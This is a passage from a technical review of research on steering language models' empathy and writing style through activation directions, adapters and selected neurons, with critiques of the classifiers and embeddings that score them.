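Each remainder has a squared length of 1 − c², so the cosine between them is −c(1 − c²)/(1 − c²) = −c. For instance, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of −0.6, and their remainders, (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), have a cosine of +0.6.

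With a third direction d, the cosine between the remainders of a and b is

−(c_ab − c_ad c_bd) / √((1 − c_ad²)(1 − c_bd²))

The cosines after the removal are fully determined by the cosines before it. Let a be emotional reactions, b interpretations and d explorations. Llama's original cosines are c_ab = −0.29, c_ad = 0.08 and c_bd = −0.45, and the formula gives 0.29, which matches the value Ha and colleagues report.

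Steering with the remainders is more informative, because the cosines don't determine its effect on the text. In Llama, the remainder for explorations kept 84% of the original effect, while the remainder for interpretations kept only 50%. The part that interpretations share with the other components therefore seems to contribute to their effect, although this was a single run.

### Changing one component at a time

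Adding a direction usually changed other components as well as its own. In Llama, adding the explorations direction at α = 1 raised explorations by 0.57 and lowered emotional reactions by 0.23. Adding the emotional reactions direction raised emotional reactions by 0.08 but lowered interpretations by 0.15. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may replace sympathetic phrases. The choice of training replies also contributed to these side effects. In the comparison with matched replies, the drop in emotional reactions from adding the explorations direction shrank from 0.12 to 0.05.

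Written instructions had larger effects. When Ha and colleagues asked the models for understanding and one open-ended question, the explorations score rose from almost zero to between 1.2 and 1.7 in all three. They conclude that prompts shift the whole profile rather than isolating one component. But asking Llama to acknowledge feelings warmly raised its emotional reactions score by 0.45 and lowered the other two scores by less than 0.1 each, a more selective change than steering produced. In Qwen and Mistral, the same instruction also raised the interpretations score.

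The apparent size of the steering effects depends on which model scores the replies. The table compares the changes at α = 2 measured by the EPITOME classifier with those measured by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that applied EPITOME's annotation questions to the same replies.

| Direction | Model | Classifier, unsteered | Change | GPT-5-mini, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Llama | 0.86 | +0.07 | 1.67 | +0.18 |
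| Emotional reactions | Qwen | 1.14 | +0.24 | 1.69 | +0.20 |
| Emotional reactions | Mistral | 1.03 | +0.16 | 1.60 | +0.32 |
| Explorations | Llama | 0.15 | +0.93 | 1.15 | +0.33 |
| Explorations | Qwen | 0.32 | +0.35 | 1.03 | +0.24 |
| Explorations | Mistral | 0.02 | +0.68 | 0.90 | +0.19 |
| Interpretations | Llama | 0.46 | +1.08 | 1.88 | +0.07 |
| Interpretations | Qwen | 0.16 | +0.47 | 1.78 | −0.01 |
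| Interpretations | Mistral | 0.24 | +1.36 | 1.75 | +0.15 |

For emotional reactions, both measures show modest gains. For interpretations, the classifier shows a large gain and GPT-5-mini almost none, but GPT-5-mini's scores had little room to rise because it had already given the unsteered replies nearly full marks. A bigger problem is that the classifier finds that Mistral hardly ever expresses understanding in its unsteered replies, while GPT-5-mini finds that it nearly always does so strongly.

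The classifier may sometimes score replies too highly. In one example, a user had posted about the pleasure of lying on the grass on the way home. With the interpretations direction added, Mistral's reply expressed complete agreement and added that people forget to take breaks "in our fast-paced lives". The classifier scored this reply 2 and the unsteered reply 0, although the steered reply consists of agreement and general remarks and shows hardly any understanding of that particular user.

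### How much warmer the affective direction makes a reply

Jisun derived a direction for each component of empathy from 100 exchanges with a strong score for that component and 100 with a score of 0. The directions still separated the two groups after Jisun removed whatever a score based on the surface of the text could predict. Jisun then added the direction for emotional reactions while the models answered 40 emotional and 10 neutral messages, and compared the effect with the gap between a model's unsteered replies to emotional and to neutral messages. A retrained EPITOME classifier produced the scores.

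| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% |

The gain in Llama appeared only at a layer that Jisun had selected without the control for surface features. In Gemma, tripling the strength did not help. In Qwen and Llama, neither adding the interpretations direction nor adding random directions of the same length raised the affective score, so the gains there are specific to the affective direction. Ha and colleagues, who used a different layer and other messages, also found a larger effect on emotional reactions in Qwen than in Llama.

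The shares make steering look weaker than it was, because replies to emotional messages were already warm. The scale ends at 2, and the natural gap of 1.39 means that Llama's replies to these messages averaged at least 1.39 without steering, so steering could have added at most 0.61. Replies to neutral messages had much more room to become warmer, but the direction made almost no difference to them. It seems to strengthen warmth where warmth already suits the message, much as the emotion circuits in Qwen mostly strengthened a tone that suited the event. That would be useful in an assistant, but it also means that the direction does not produce warmth by itself.

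### Persona prompts

Telling a model what kind of person it is can change its empathy more than steering does. When Ha and colleagues put "You are a cynical person" before the user's post, emotional reactions in the replies fell by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral, compared with "You are a person". "You are an empathetic person" raised them by 0.10 to 0.18.

The components of empathy did not always change in the same direction. In Llama, the personas "engineer" and "black person" both lowered emotional reactions but raised interpretations, by 0.48 for "black person". An overall empathy score would not have shown the loss of warmth. Interpretations did not rise in the other two models. Adding the direction for emotional reactions widened the gap in warmth between "person" and "black person" from 0.11 to 0.18, because "person", the neutral persona, gained more.

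Ha and colleagues then asked how much of what a persona prompt changes inside the model lies along their three directions. For each persona, they calculated the average shift d in the activations and the share of its squared length that the three directions can account for:

f = ‖Qᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

The columns of Q are three perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the three directions. The average share was 2.6 to 3.1%, compared with less than 0.1% for a random three-dimensional space. Ha and colleagues conclude that persona prompts affect empathy largely through something other than the three directions.

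A persona prompt changes much more than empathy, so a small share of change along an empathy direction does not by itself show that empathic writing is several properties. Suppose that a prompt moves the activations by 1 along the empathy direction and by 5 along an unrelated direction for vocabulary. The empathy direction then accounts for 1/26 of the squared change, or about 4%, even if movement along it causes the entire change in empathy.

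Comparing activations with scores gives better evidence. In Llama and Mistral, steering raised both the score for emotional reactions and the activations' cosine with the direction that distinguishes warm Reddit replies from others. Persona prompts could change the score a lot, but the cosine never changed by more than 0.055 for any persona or model. A model can evidently write coldly without its activations moving far along that direction. One could test whether the small movement matters by holding the cosine fixed while the model writes as the cynical persona, and checking whether the warmth returns.

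### Testing the measure before the model

When steering leaves a score unchanged, either the text has not become more empathic or the measure cannot detect the change. Jisun therefore ran positive controls, tests on texts where a difference should be obvious. Every measure had to distinguish replies to emotional messages from replies to neutral ones.

All three automated measures (a classifier, GPT-4o and a model from the company Moonshot AI) found a clear difference in affective empathy, but their results for cognitive empathy were inconsistent. GPT-4o found a clear difference in cognitive empathy in all three tested models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), while the Moonshot model found one only in Gemma. The classifier found a moderate difference in Llama and Gemma and none in Qwen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between GPT-4o and the Moonshot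 model was 0.70 to 0.84 on affective empathy. On cognitive empathy, it was 0.44 for Gemma's replies, 0.24 for Llama's and −0.02 for Qwen's.

A harder control used 16 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply showed more understanding by naming the person's particular experience, while the other acknowledged it only in general terms. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily be chance. One reason it distinguishes poorly between replies is that it gave none of the 617 test replies the middle score for interpretations. This is probably because only 115 of the 3,081 Reddit replies in its training data had a weak interpretation.

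Adding the interpretations direction did not measurably raise cognitive empathy in any model. Given the failed control, Jisun calls the effect unmeasurable instead of concluding that there is none. The measure could have missed a small effect. The large effects that Ha and colleagues found for interpretations call for similar caution. Their classifiers for interpretations and explorations also gave almost only 0s and 2s, so a small change in the text that crosses the threshold counts as a change of 2.

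When Jisun removed the interpretations direction from Gemma at every layer and token, the classifier's cognitive score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.31 when random directions were removed. The affective score stayed high. GPT-4o's cognitive score also fell, by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, but the replies had shrunk from about 100 words to 66. After Jisun adjusted for length, GPT-4o's drop was 0.13 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The classifier's drop remained at 0.19; it uses only the first 64 tokens and does not score longer replies higher.

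The drop in Gemma's classifier score after the ablation is the best evidence in the three studies that a model needs such a direction to express understanding, but it comes from one model. The tests in Llama and Qwen used only 15 messages and could have missed all but a very large effect. The drop in Gemma is as large as the difference in score between its replies to emotional and neutral messages, so the classifier can detect a difference of that size. But those replies differ in more than understanding, and the classifier failed to distinguish replies that differed only in understanding. The ablation may therefore have removed something else that emotional replies have and factual ones lack.

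Jisun concludes that the difference between reading and writing does not explain the weak steering. The original directions came from text the model was reading, so Jisun derived a second direction from activations on the models' own replies. It was nearly perpendicular to the interpretations direction (cosines of 0.13 to 0.20), and steering with it had no large effect either.

This conclusion goes too far, because nobody rated the replies used to find the second direction. Jisun sorted them by whether the exchange in the prompt contained a strong interpretation, and told the model to be an empathetic counsellor in both cases. The direction therefore separates replies to two kinds of input, and the replies may have been equally understanding. A direction found from replies that people had rated high or low for understanding could still work better.

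### Whether readers would notice

Agreement on cognitive empathy can be stronger than this. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers, language models and three communication experts rate 200 text conversations in which a person offered support. The table shows agreement on the EPITOME components, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns compare each group with the experts' median rating.

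| Component | Between pairs of experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, even on interpretations. But the experts often agreed poorly on interpretations, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to unclear definitions. Explorations are easier to rate because a question is visible in the text. The conversations also came from many different people, so the replies probably varied more than those of a single model with and without steering, and raters agree more easily when the differences are large.

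Jisun also asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies. On hand-made pairs in which one reply was supposed to be warmer, they chose that reply in 23 of the 42 cases where they expressed a preference. They did no better on pairs that differed in understanding (21 of 47). When they compared Qwen's replies with and without the affective direction, they preferred the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and saw no difference 19 times. Since the volunteers could not reliably identify the warmer reply even in the hand-made pairs, these votes are not evidence that steering failed. The hand-made pairs may also have differed less than Jisun intended.

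Without reliable readers, there is no way to tell whether steering adds empathy or just emotional language. The affective direction and the classifier that scores it both derive from the same kind of EPITOME labels, so a reply with more phrases like "it pains me to hear that" will score higher even if it responds no better to the person. The "loving" direction in Claude raises the same question. One of Jisun's examples shows how a reply can be emotional without being empathic. A user writes that a sibling has refused to talk since an argument last year, and the model answers, "I can sense the pain in your voice," although the user typed the message and there was no voice to hear.

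Readers could help separate empathy from stock phrases of sympathy by judging how well each steered reply fits the message it answers and how well it fits another user's message. Added empathy should make the reply fit its own message better, whereas stock phrases would fit both equally well.

The choice of readers would also affect the answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' sets of conversations, the people seeking support had rated the replies themselves. On six of nine questions, their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (a median of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowdworkers were simply generous. Even so, experts might confirm that steering adds empathy as EPITOME defines it, while the people receiving the replies feel no better understood.

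## Writing style as a direction in activation space

To derive an emotion direction, researchers subtract baseline activations that lack the emotion, such as those for a flat reply or the average across other emotions. A baseline for a writing style is harder to choose. Flat prose is a reasonable opposite of warm prose, but Shakespeare's style has no opposite, and neither does a colleague's distinctive way of writing emails.

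In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for each style by subtracting the model's mean activations on texts in all the other styles from its mean activations on texts in that style. They used restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled with six emotions, and 18,395 lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. They added the vectors to layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. When steered towards Shakespeare and asked to define happiness, the model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". Classifiers scored the results for sentiment and emotion, but the paper supports the Shakespeare result only with examples. Steering towards a sentiment or emotion had almost no effect on answers to factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

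With this method, a style's vector depends on which other styles are in the collection. Adding Dickens would change the Shakespearean vector even if the Shakespearean text stayed the same. The six emotions at least form a conventional list, but there is no complete list of authors to use.

### What readers noticed

Several of the same researchers later tested such vectors with human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights. The model answered 19 prompts at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 participants read the 48 replies to one prompt and rated them from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The last column of the table shows the correlation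 between the average ratings and an automatic emotion classifier's scores.

| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Readers noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. But for most emotions, comprehensibility began to fall at a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2, so the high ratings at 0.35 went to texts that had become harder to follow. The fall was steepest for disgust and surprise, which means the surprise vector made the text harder to follow without making it sound surprised.

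The correlations average 0.776. They measure agreement about emotional intensity, although the paper's abstract describes it as agreement about quality. Each correlation is computed from only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength, and two series that both rise with strength will correlate highly even if readers and the classifier disagree about which of two replies at the same strength is sadder. Readers and the classifier visibly disagreed about anger. The classifier's anger score reached only about 0.2 out of 1 while its disgust score passed 0.5, whereas readers noticed more anger, mixed with disgust and sadness.

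Diallo and colleagues count emotional tone as a kind of style, and their participants judged only tone. The study did not test whether readers would recognise an author in steered text.

### How topic gets into the vector

When Alpaca was steered with the vector for positive restaurant reviews and asked to describe a typical family's day in 1980, it wrote about a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner. Konen and colleagues attribute this to the reviews being about restaurants. But the negative reviews were also about restaurants, so the subtraction should have removed the topic of food. One possible explanation is that happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service.

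The problem is worse with two authors. If one writes about gardens in short sentences and the other about tax in long ones, the subtraction mixes topic with sentence length, just as it mixes text length with warmth when the warm texts are longer. The resulting vector would shorten the sentences of a tax guide but also add material about gardens.

If a gardener writes about gardens in short sentences, subtracting the activations of neutral versions of those texts would cancel the topic and leave the style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. For each prompt a user has answered in the past, they have GPT-3.5 write a generic answer and subtract its activation from that of the user's answer. The average of these differences is the user's style vector.

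The remedy works only to the extent that the two answers have the same content. The paper's example prompt is an email's subject line. A model given only the subject line has no information about what the user went on to write, so the difference between the answers will include some of the email's content. *SteerX* (2025) raises a related objection to vectors built from a user's whole history, and tries to isolate the parts that reflect the user's preferences.

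Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence in a generated text matches the text the user actually wrote. In Llama-2-7B, steering raised the score from 0.251 to 0.283 for rewritten tweets and from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers. The score for abstracts barely rose, from 0.2056 to 0.2060. A vector that encoded a researcher's favourite subject could also raise the score for titles, so word overlap is a poor way to check whether the vector captures topic as well as style.

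Steered output can drift off topic even when the paired texts match in content. The lines of Shakespeare and their translations have the same meaning, but Alpaca's steered definition of happiness also describes the soul commending itself to the Lord. Old-fashioned English and religion often occur together in training data, so steering towards one may also introduce the other.

The neutral contrast also introduces a difference because a person wrote one side and a language model wrote the other. As a result, every user's vector could encode typing errors, abrupt endings and strong opinions. Subtracting the average of all users' vectors from each vector would remove what they share.

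### Scoring a match with an author

Researchers usually use authorship embeddings to measure how closely a text resembles an author's writing. A separate network, trained to place texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart, turns each text into a vector. The style score is the cosine similarity between the vector of a generated text and that of the author's real writing.

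*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) uses three such networks. LUAR learned to recognise whether two texts have the same author. StyleCAV learned from Reddit posts to separate style from topic, and StyleDistance learned from artificial near-paraphrases in different styles. The paper's main results convert each cosine c to (1 + c)/2, so a score of 0.5 means no similarity and 0.66 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.32.

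In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a score comes from topic for their own embedding. They trained it on abstracts by 203 AI researchers and assigned each new abstract to the author whose known abstracts lay nearest. This identified the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% by guessing. They then had a model write abstracts of the same papers from an outline, with no information about the author. The embedding still identified the right author for 31.0% of these. Content alone could therefore account for most of its success with real abstracts.

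In a reversed test, a model wrote up somebody else's paper in an author's style, and accuracy fell to 0.3%. Popp and colleagues point out that either the embedding cannot recognise a style in unfamiliar content, or the model cannot apply the style to it.

Style scores can also rise as text breaks down. When Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.9, the LUAR cosine rose from 0.247 to 0.375, which on its own would have favored increasing the strength further. But similarity in meaning to the source text fell from 0.761 to 0.296, and StyleCAV fell from 0.409 to 0.311.

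### Rewriting one aspect at a time

If an author has no opposite, one can still make an opposite for each aspect of the writing. Tran and colleagues start from a sample of the target author's texts and have the model rewrite it four times with one aspect reversed. A funny text becomes serious, for instance, or a first-person text moves to the third person. They took seven aspects from works on rhetoric and composition: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface form, such as capitals and emojis. For aspect d, the direction is

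s_d = h(t) − mean(h on the four rewrites)

where t is the author's sample.

Changing only one aspect of style is difficult. Reversing the syntax of "He chewed the sofa. I bought another. He chewed that." gives "After he had chewed the sofa, I bought another, which he chewed as well" and also removes the deadpan tone. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how much the rewrites changed each of six aspects. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of rewrites for vocabulary, 93.5% for tone, 87% for syntax, 63.5% for perspective, 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure.

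The final method merges four directions that did well on development data: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. The rewrites isolated three of these aspects worse than any others. Rewrites that changed more of the writing at once may have produced more useful vectors. The scores of single directions are consistent with this. In Llama-3.2-3B, figurative language alone reached a StyleCAV cosine of 0.463, and the four together reached 0.485, while merging every aspect gave only 0.388. A single contrast with a neutral rewrite, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, reached 0.055. It also preserved the meaning better, so it may have steered the model less strongly. Most of the improvement came from subtracting an opposite text instead of a neutral one, and combining the aspects added little.

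### A backbone and its residuals

The directions for different aspects of style were very similar. Tran and colleagues call the first principal component of these directions, which captures what they share, an "authorship backbone". After the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs of directions had negative cosine similarity, with perspective and structure opposed to syntax and vocabulary. They conclude that each aspect adds its own correction to a common core and that these corrections conflict.

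The directions are similar partly because of how they are constructed. Each is the same h(t) minus the representation of a text that the model wrote, so they all contain whatever distinguishes the author from the model, and much of that may distinguish any human writer from the model. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone could partly reflect the rewriting model. Comparing different authors' backbones would help, because a backbone that hardly varied between authors could not identify any one of them.

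The conflict matters for how to combine the directions, because averaging them partly cancels the components on which they disagree. Suppose the direction for tone is (4, 3) and the one for perspective is (4, −1). The first number is the shared backbone, and the second might be something like formality, where the two directions have opposite signs. Their average is (4, 1), which keeps the backbone at 4 but reduces the second number for tone from 3 to 1.

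Tran and colleagues instead use a method called PCB merging, which gives more weight to large entries and to directions that agree with the rest:

s = Σ (R_d + A_d) ⊙ s_d

Here R_d is the share that aspect d contributes to the total size of each entry, and A_d is the cosine between its direction and the other directions combined. In the example, R is (0.5, 0.75) for tone and (0.5, 0.25) for perspective, and A is 0.63 for both. The merged vector is about (9.0, 3.3). Its second entry is 36% of the first, compared with 25% in the plain average, so more of the tone direction's correction remains.

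Tone outweighs perspective here because its second number is larger. If the two directions were (4, 2) and (4, −2), PCB merging would cancel the second number, as averaging does. A single vector cannot push the same quantity both up and down. The merged vector in the example is also more than twice as long as the average, so the two must be rescaled before they can be compared at the same steering strength.

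Nor are negative cosines after the removal of a backbone surprising. Taking the average direction out of (4, 3) and (4, −1) leaves (−0.47, 1.88) and (0.47, −1.88), which are exact opposites, and the same would happen with any two vectors that do not lie on one line. With more vectors, the remainders still add up to zero, so they cannot all agree. For six remainders of equal length, the average cosine c satisfies

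6 + 30c = 0

because the squared length of their sum is zero, and so c = −0.2. Removing a principal component instead of the average has a similar effect. That 60% of the pairs disagreed is thus no evidence of conflict in the model. The grouping is more informative, since algebra does not determine that perspective and structure end up on one side and syntax and vocabulary on the other.

Steering provides the best evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the backbone alone gave a StyleCAV cosine of 0.267. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.339, and adding them with the sign reversed lowered it to 0.153. Reversing the sign doesn't change the size of the added part, so size cannot explain the difference. The remainders therefore contain some of the author's style, as measured by StyleCAV, even if they are useless without the backbone.

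### Results on Reddit, Twitter and longer texts

Tran and colleagues tested the method by rewriting one person's text in the style of another, using 3,600 pairs from Reddit, 1,496 from Twitter and 100 longer pieces. The table compares it with a plain instruction to imitate the author, with steering by a single neutral contrast, and with TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate authors. All results except TinyStyler's are for Qwen3-4B. Overlap is ROUGE-L with the target author's sample, and a high value suggests copying. Length is relative to the source text.

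| Test | Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Instruction | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.26 |
| Reddit | Single contrast | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.58 |
| Reddit | TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| Reddit | Aspects | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.26 |
| Twitter | Instruction | 0.814 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.428 | 4.40 |
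| Twitter | Single contrast | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.707 | 0.052 | 1.20 |
| Twitter | TinyStyler | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.095 | 2.33 |
| Twitter | Aspects | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.050 | 1.16 |
| Longer texts | Instruction | 0.767 | 0.747 | 0.649 | 0.370 | 1.50 |
| Longer texts | Single contrast | 0.658 | 0.701 | 0.836 | 0.103 | 0.97 |
| Longer texts | TinyStyler | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.083 | 0.32 |
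| Longer texts | Aspects | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.863 | 0.103 | 1.00 |

The plain instruction has the highest LUAR scores because the model copied from the sample, which made its rewrites of Reddit posts 14 times as long as the originals on average. Length also complicates the comparison with TinyStyler, since a longer text gives the embedding more to match. TinyStyler scores highest on StyleCAV for the short texts, but it learned from embeddings of the same kind, which may give it an advantage.

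The comparison between the aspect method and a single contrast is cleaner. In Qwen, the two differed little in style (by 0.005, 0.002 and 0.016 on LUAR), and the aspect method's clearest gain was in preserving the original meaning. The style differences were mostly larger in Llama, with a StyleCAV score on Reddit of 0.676 against 0.552.

People preferred the aspect method to TinyStyler in 114 of 210 judgments on Reddit texts, preferred TinyStyler in 71, and called the other 25 ties. GPT-4.1's judgments also favored the aspect method on all three tests. Neither comparison included the single contrast, so we don't yet know whether dividing style into aspects makes a difference to readers.

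Some of the published rewrites look more like caricature than imitation. In one example, the original post argued soberly that a football manager still had plans for Wayne Rooney. When steered towards a casual writer's style, the model produced "you're assuming roonee is on the market lol no u r soooo wrong lol". The casual writer's sample has missing apostrophes and a "lol" but no misspelled names, so the model seems to have exaggerated a casual register. The rewrite also leaves out the manager.

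### Predicting a style from three texts

All these methods compute a new vector for each author from paired texts. Popp and colleagues trained a network to predict the vector directly from three of the author's abstracts. They trained another to predict an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. For an input x, steering adds a constant v to the output of a layer, while an adapter changes W₀x to

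W₀x + BAx

where W₀ is an existing weight matrix and A and B are narrow matrices that need little storage. Because the added term contains x, it varies with what the model is processing.

Qwen3-4B wrote abstracts from outlines of papers. The table shows how often the embedding identified the intended author, and how often a language model judge preferred the generated abstract to the real one. None of the training data included the "unseen" authors. "Fine-tuning" means one adapter trained for all authors, with the three abstracts in the prompt.

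| Method | Identified, seen | Preferred, seen | Identified, unseen | Preferred, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Computed vector | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
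| Real abstract | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

On one test abstract from each of 203 seen authors, the computed vector gained 7 abstracts compared with giving the model no author information, the predicted vector gained 8, and the predicted adapter gained 11. The gains for the 328 unseen authors were larger, at 11, 18 and 28 respectively. Popp and colleagues concede that all of these gains might come from a general shift towards human-written abstracts, since they did not check whether the predicted vectors differ between authors. A simple test would be to give the model another author's vector.

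Popp and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between style and quality. The quality measure makes this hard to assess, because the judge preferred the model's default prose to the real abstracts 98% of the time. A perfect imitation would be indistinguishable from the real abstract and would win about half the time, so successful imitation would lower the score from 98% to about 50% whatever the quality of the prose. Only the further fall to 38% suggests a defect, and Popp and colleagues did find frequent repetitions in the fine-tuned model's abstracts.

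The predicted and computed vectors were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between −0.03 and −0.05 in layers 18 to 20, although they identified authors about equally well. Popp and colleagues infer that at least two unrelated directions can convey an author's style, so there need not be one correct direction. If they are right, finding a vector that produces a style is weaker evidence of having located that style. But the two vectors, which gained 7 and 8 abstracts, may have little in common beyond making the prose less like a model's. The predicted vectors also act on all 36 layers, so comparing three of them does not show whether the two methods work in the same way.

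The choice of layers also complicates attempts to locate style. Computed vectors gave 36.0% author-identification accuracy on validation data when added to layers 18 to 20, but only 2.5% when added to every layer. Predicted vectors worked in all 36 layers. Popp and colleagues conclude that the important layers depend on the intervention. However, the drop may be due to strength, since they added the computed vectors to every layer at full strength, while Diallo and colleagues steered every layer successfully at a strength of about 0.15.

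### When an author's style changes with the subject

Suppose a vet writes brisk notes about vaccinations, with sentences 3 units shorter than neutral prose, and long, gentle letters when an animal has died, with sentences 3 units longer. Averaged over equal numbers of both, her style vector has a 0 for sentence length, so it loses the contrast that makes her writing most recognisable. An adapter could keep this contrast. If x is 1 when the text concerns a death and −1 when it concerns a vaccination, then with A = 1 and B = 3 the added term BAx is 3 for the letters and −3 for the notes.

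A constant vector can still have different effects on different texts, because the later layers respond to the sum of the vector and the text's own activations. For example, steering Alpaca changed its answers to open questions far more than its answers to factual ones. But such differences come from the model, and the vector contains no information about when this particular vet is brisk and when she is gentle.

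The predicted adapters identified authors more often than the predicted vectors, by 3 abstracts for the seen authors and 10 for the unseen ones. This is only weak evidence that style needs an intervention that varies with the input, because the adapters also act on different parts of the network and on fewer layers. Scientific abstracts are also poorly suited to testing this, since they are all in one genre. A better test would use people who write in two clearly different registers and check whether steering reproduces each register in the appropriate context.

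Some recent methods no longer use one vector per person. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) groups texts into clusters and stores a style vector for each cluster. *FleetPilot* (2026) computes a new direction for each request from the request and the user's past texts, and also keeps some of those texts in the prompt. With either method, an author's style is represented partly by a rule outside the model that selects or computes the direction.

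## Writing style as a set of neurons

A style vector shifts every number in an activation, so it does not show which neurons a style depends on. Some researchers have instead looked for individual neurons that are more active on one style than on another. Such neurons are easy to find, since almost any two collections of text will differ in the activity of thousands of neurons. It is much harder to show that these neurons help the model write in the style, and some may hinder it.

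### Responding to a style and producing it

A neuron has separate weights for its input and its output. In most recent language models, each neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

to the residual stream. Here x is the rescaled stream, and Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The vectors w_gate and w_in determine which texts the neuron responds to, while w_out determines what it does to the stream. Nothing forces w_out to point the same way as the other two.

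*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares neurons' input weights (w_in) and output weights (w_out) in 12 models. It defines an enrichment neuron as one that adds more of the direction it responds to, and a depletion neuron as one that removes that direction. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end.

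Suppose the first of two numbers in the stream measures how strongly the model predicts a semicolon, and a depletion neuron reduces that number by 40%. The neuron would move a Herman Melville passage from (5, 2) to (3, 2) and a plain passage from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2). It is five times as active on the Melville passage, so a search for Melville neurons would rank it highly. But switching it off would leave that passage at (5, 2), and the model would produce more semicolons.

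In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found suppression neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. These neurons lower the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years. Yet the neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens become more common after the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end.

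*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews evidence from image recognition that units responding selectively to one class of images are often no more important to a network than unselective ones. However, it also cites a language experiment in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), removing a selective unit slightly improved classification. Switching off the emotion neurons of Zheng and colleagues likewise mostly improved recognition.

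### Switching off the source style

In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) tried to change a model's style by switching neurons off. In style transfer, a model rewrites a sentence in a target style while keeping its meaning. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and six pairs of styles, including formal and informal, polite and impolite, and Shakespearean and modern English.

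To select neurons, they ran texts in both styles through the model. For each style, they ranked the neurons with positive activations and kept the top k, trying values from 500 to 10,000 on validation data. They then dropped every neuron that was on both lists:

N_A = S′_A \ S′_B

Here S′_A and S′_B are the two lists, and N_A contains the neurons found only on the first. Removing the shared neurons matters because styles have most of their active neurons in common. An earlier selection method, designed to find neurons for particular languages, gave lists for Democratic and Republican texts that overlapped by nearly 95%, so switching off the neurons on one list would switch off most of those on the other. Removing the overlap improved the results in 11 of 12 transfer directions, by up to 7.2 percentage points.

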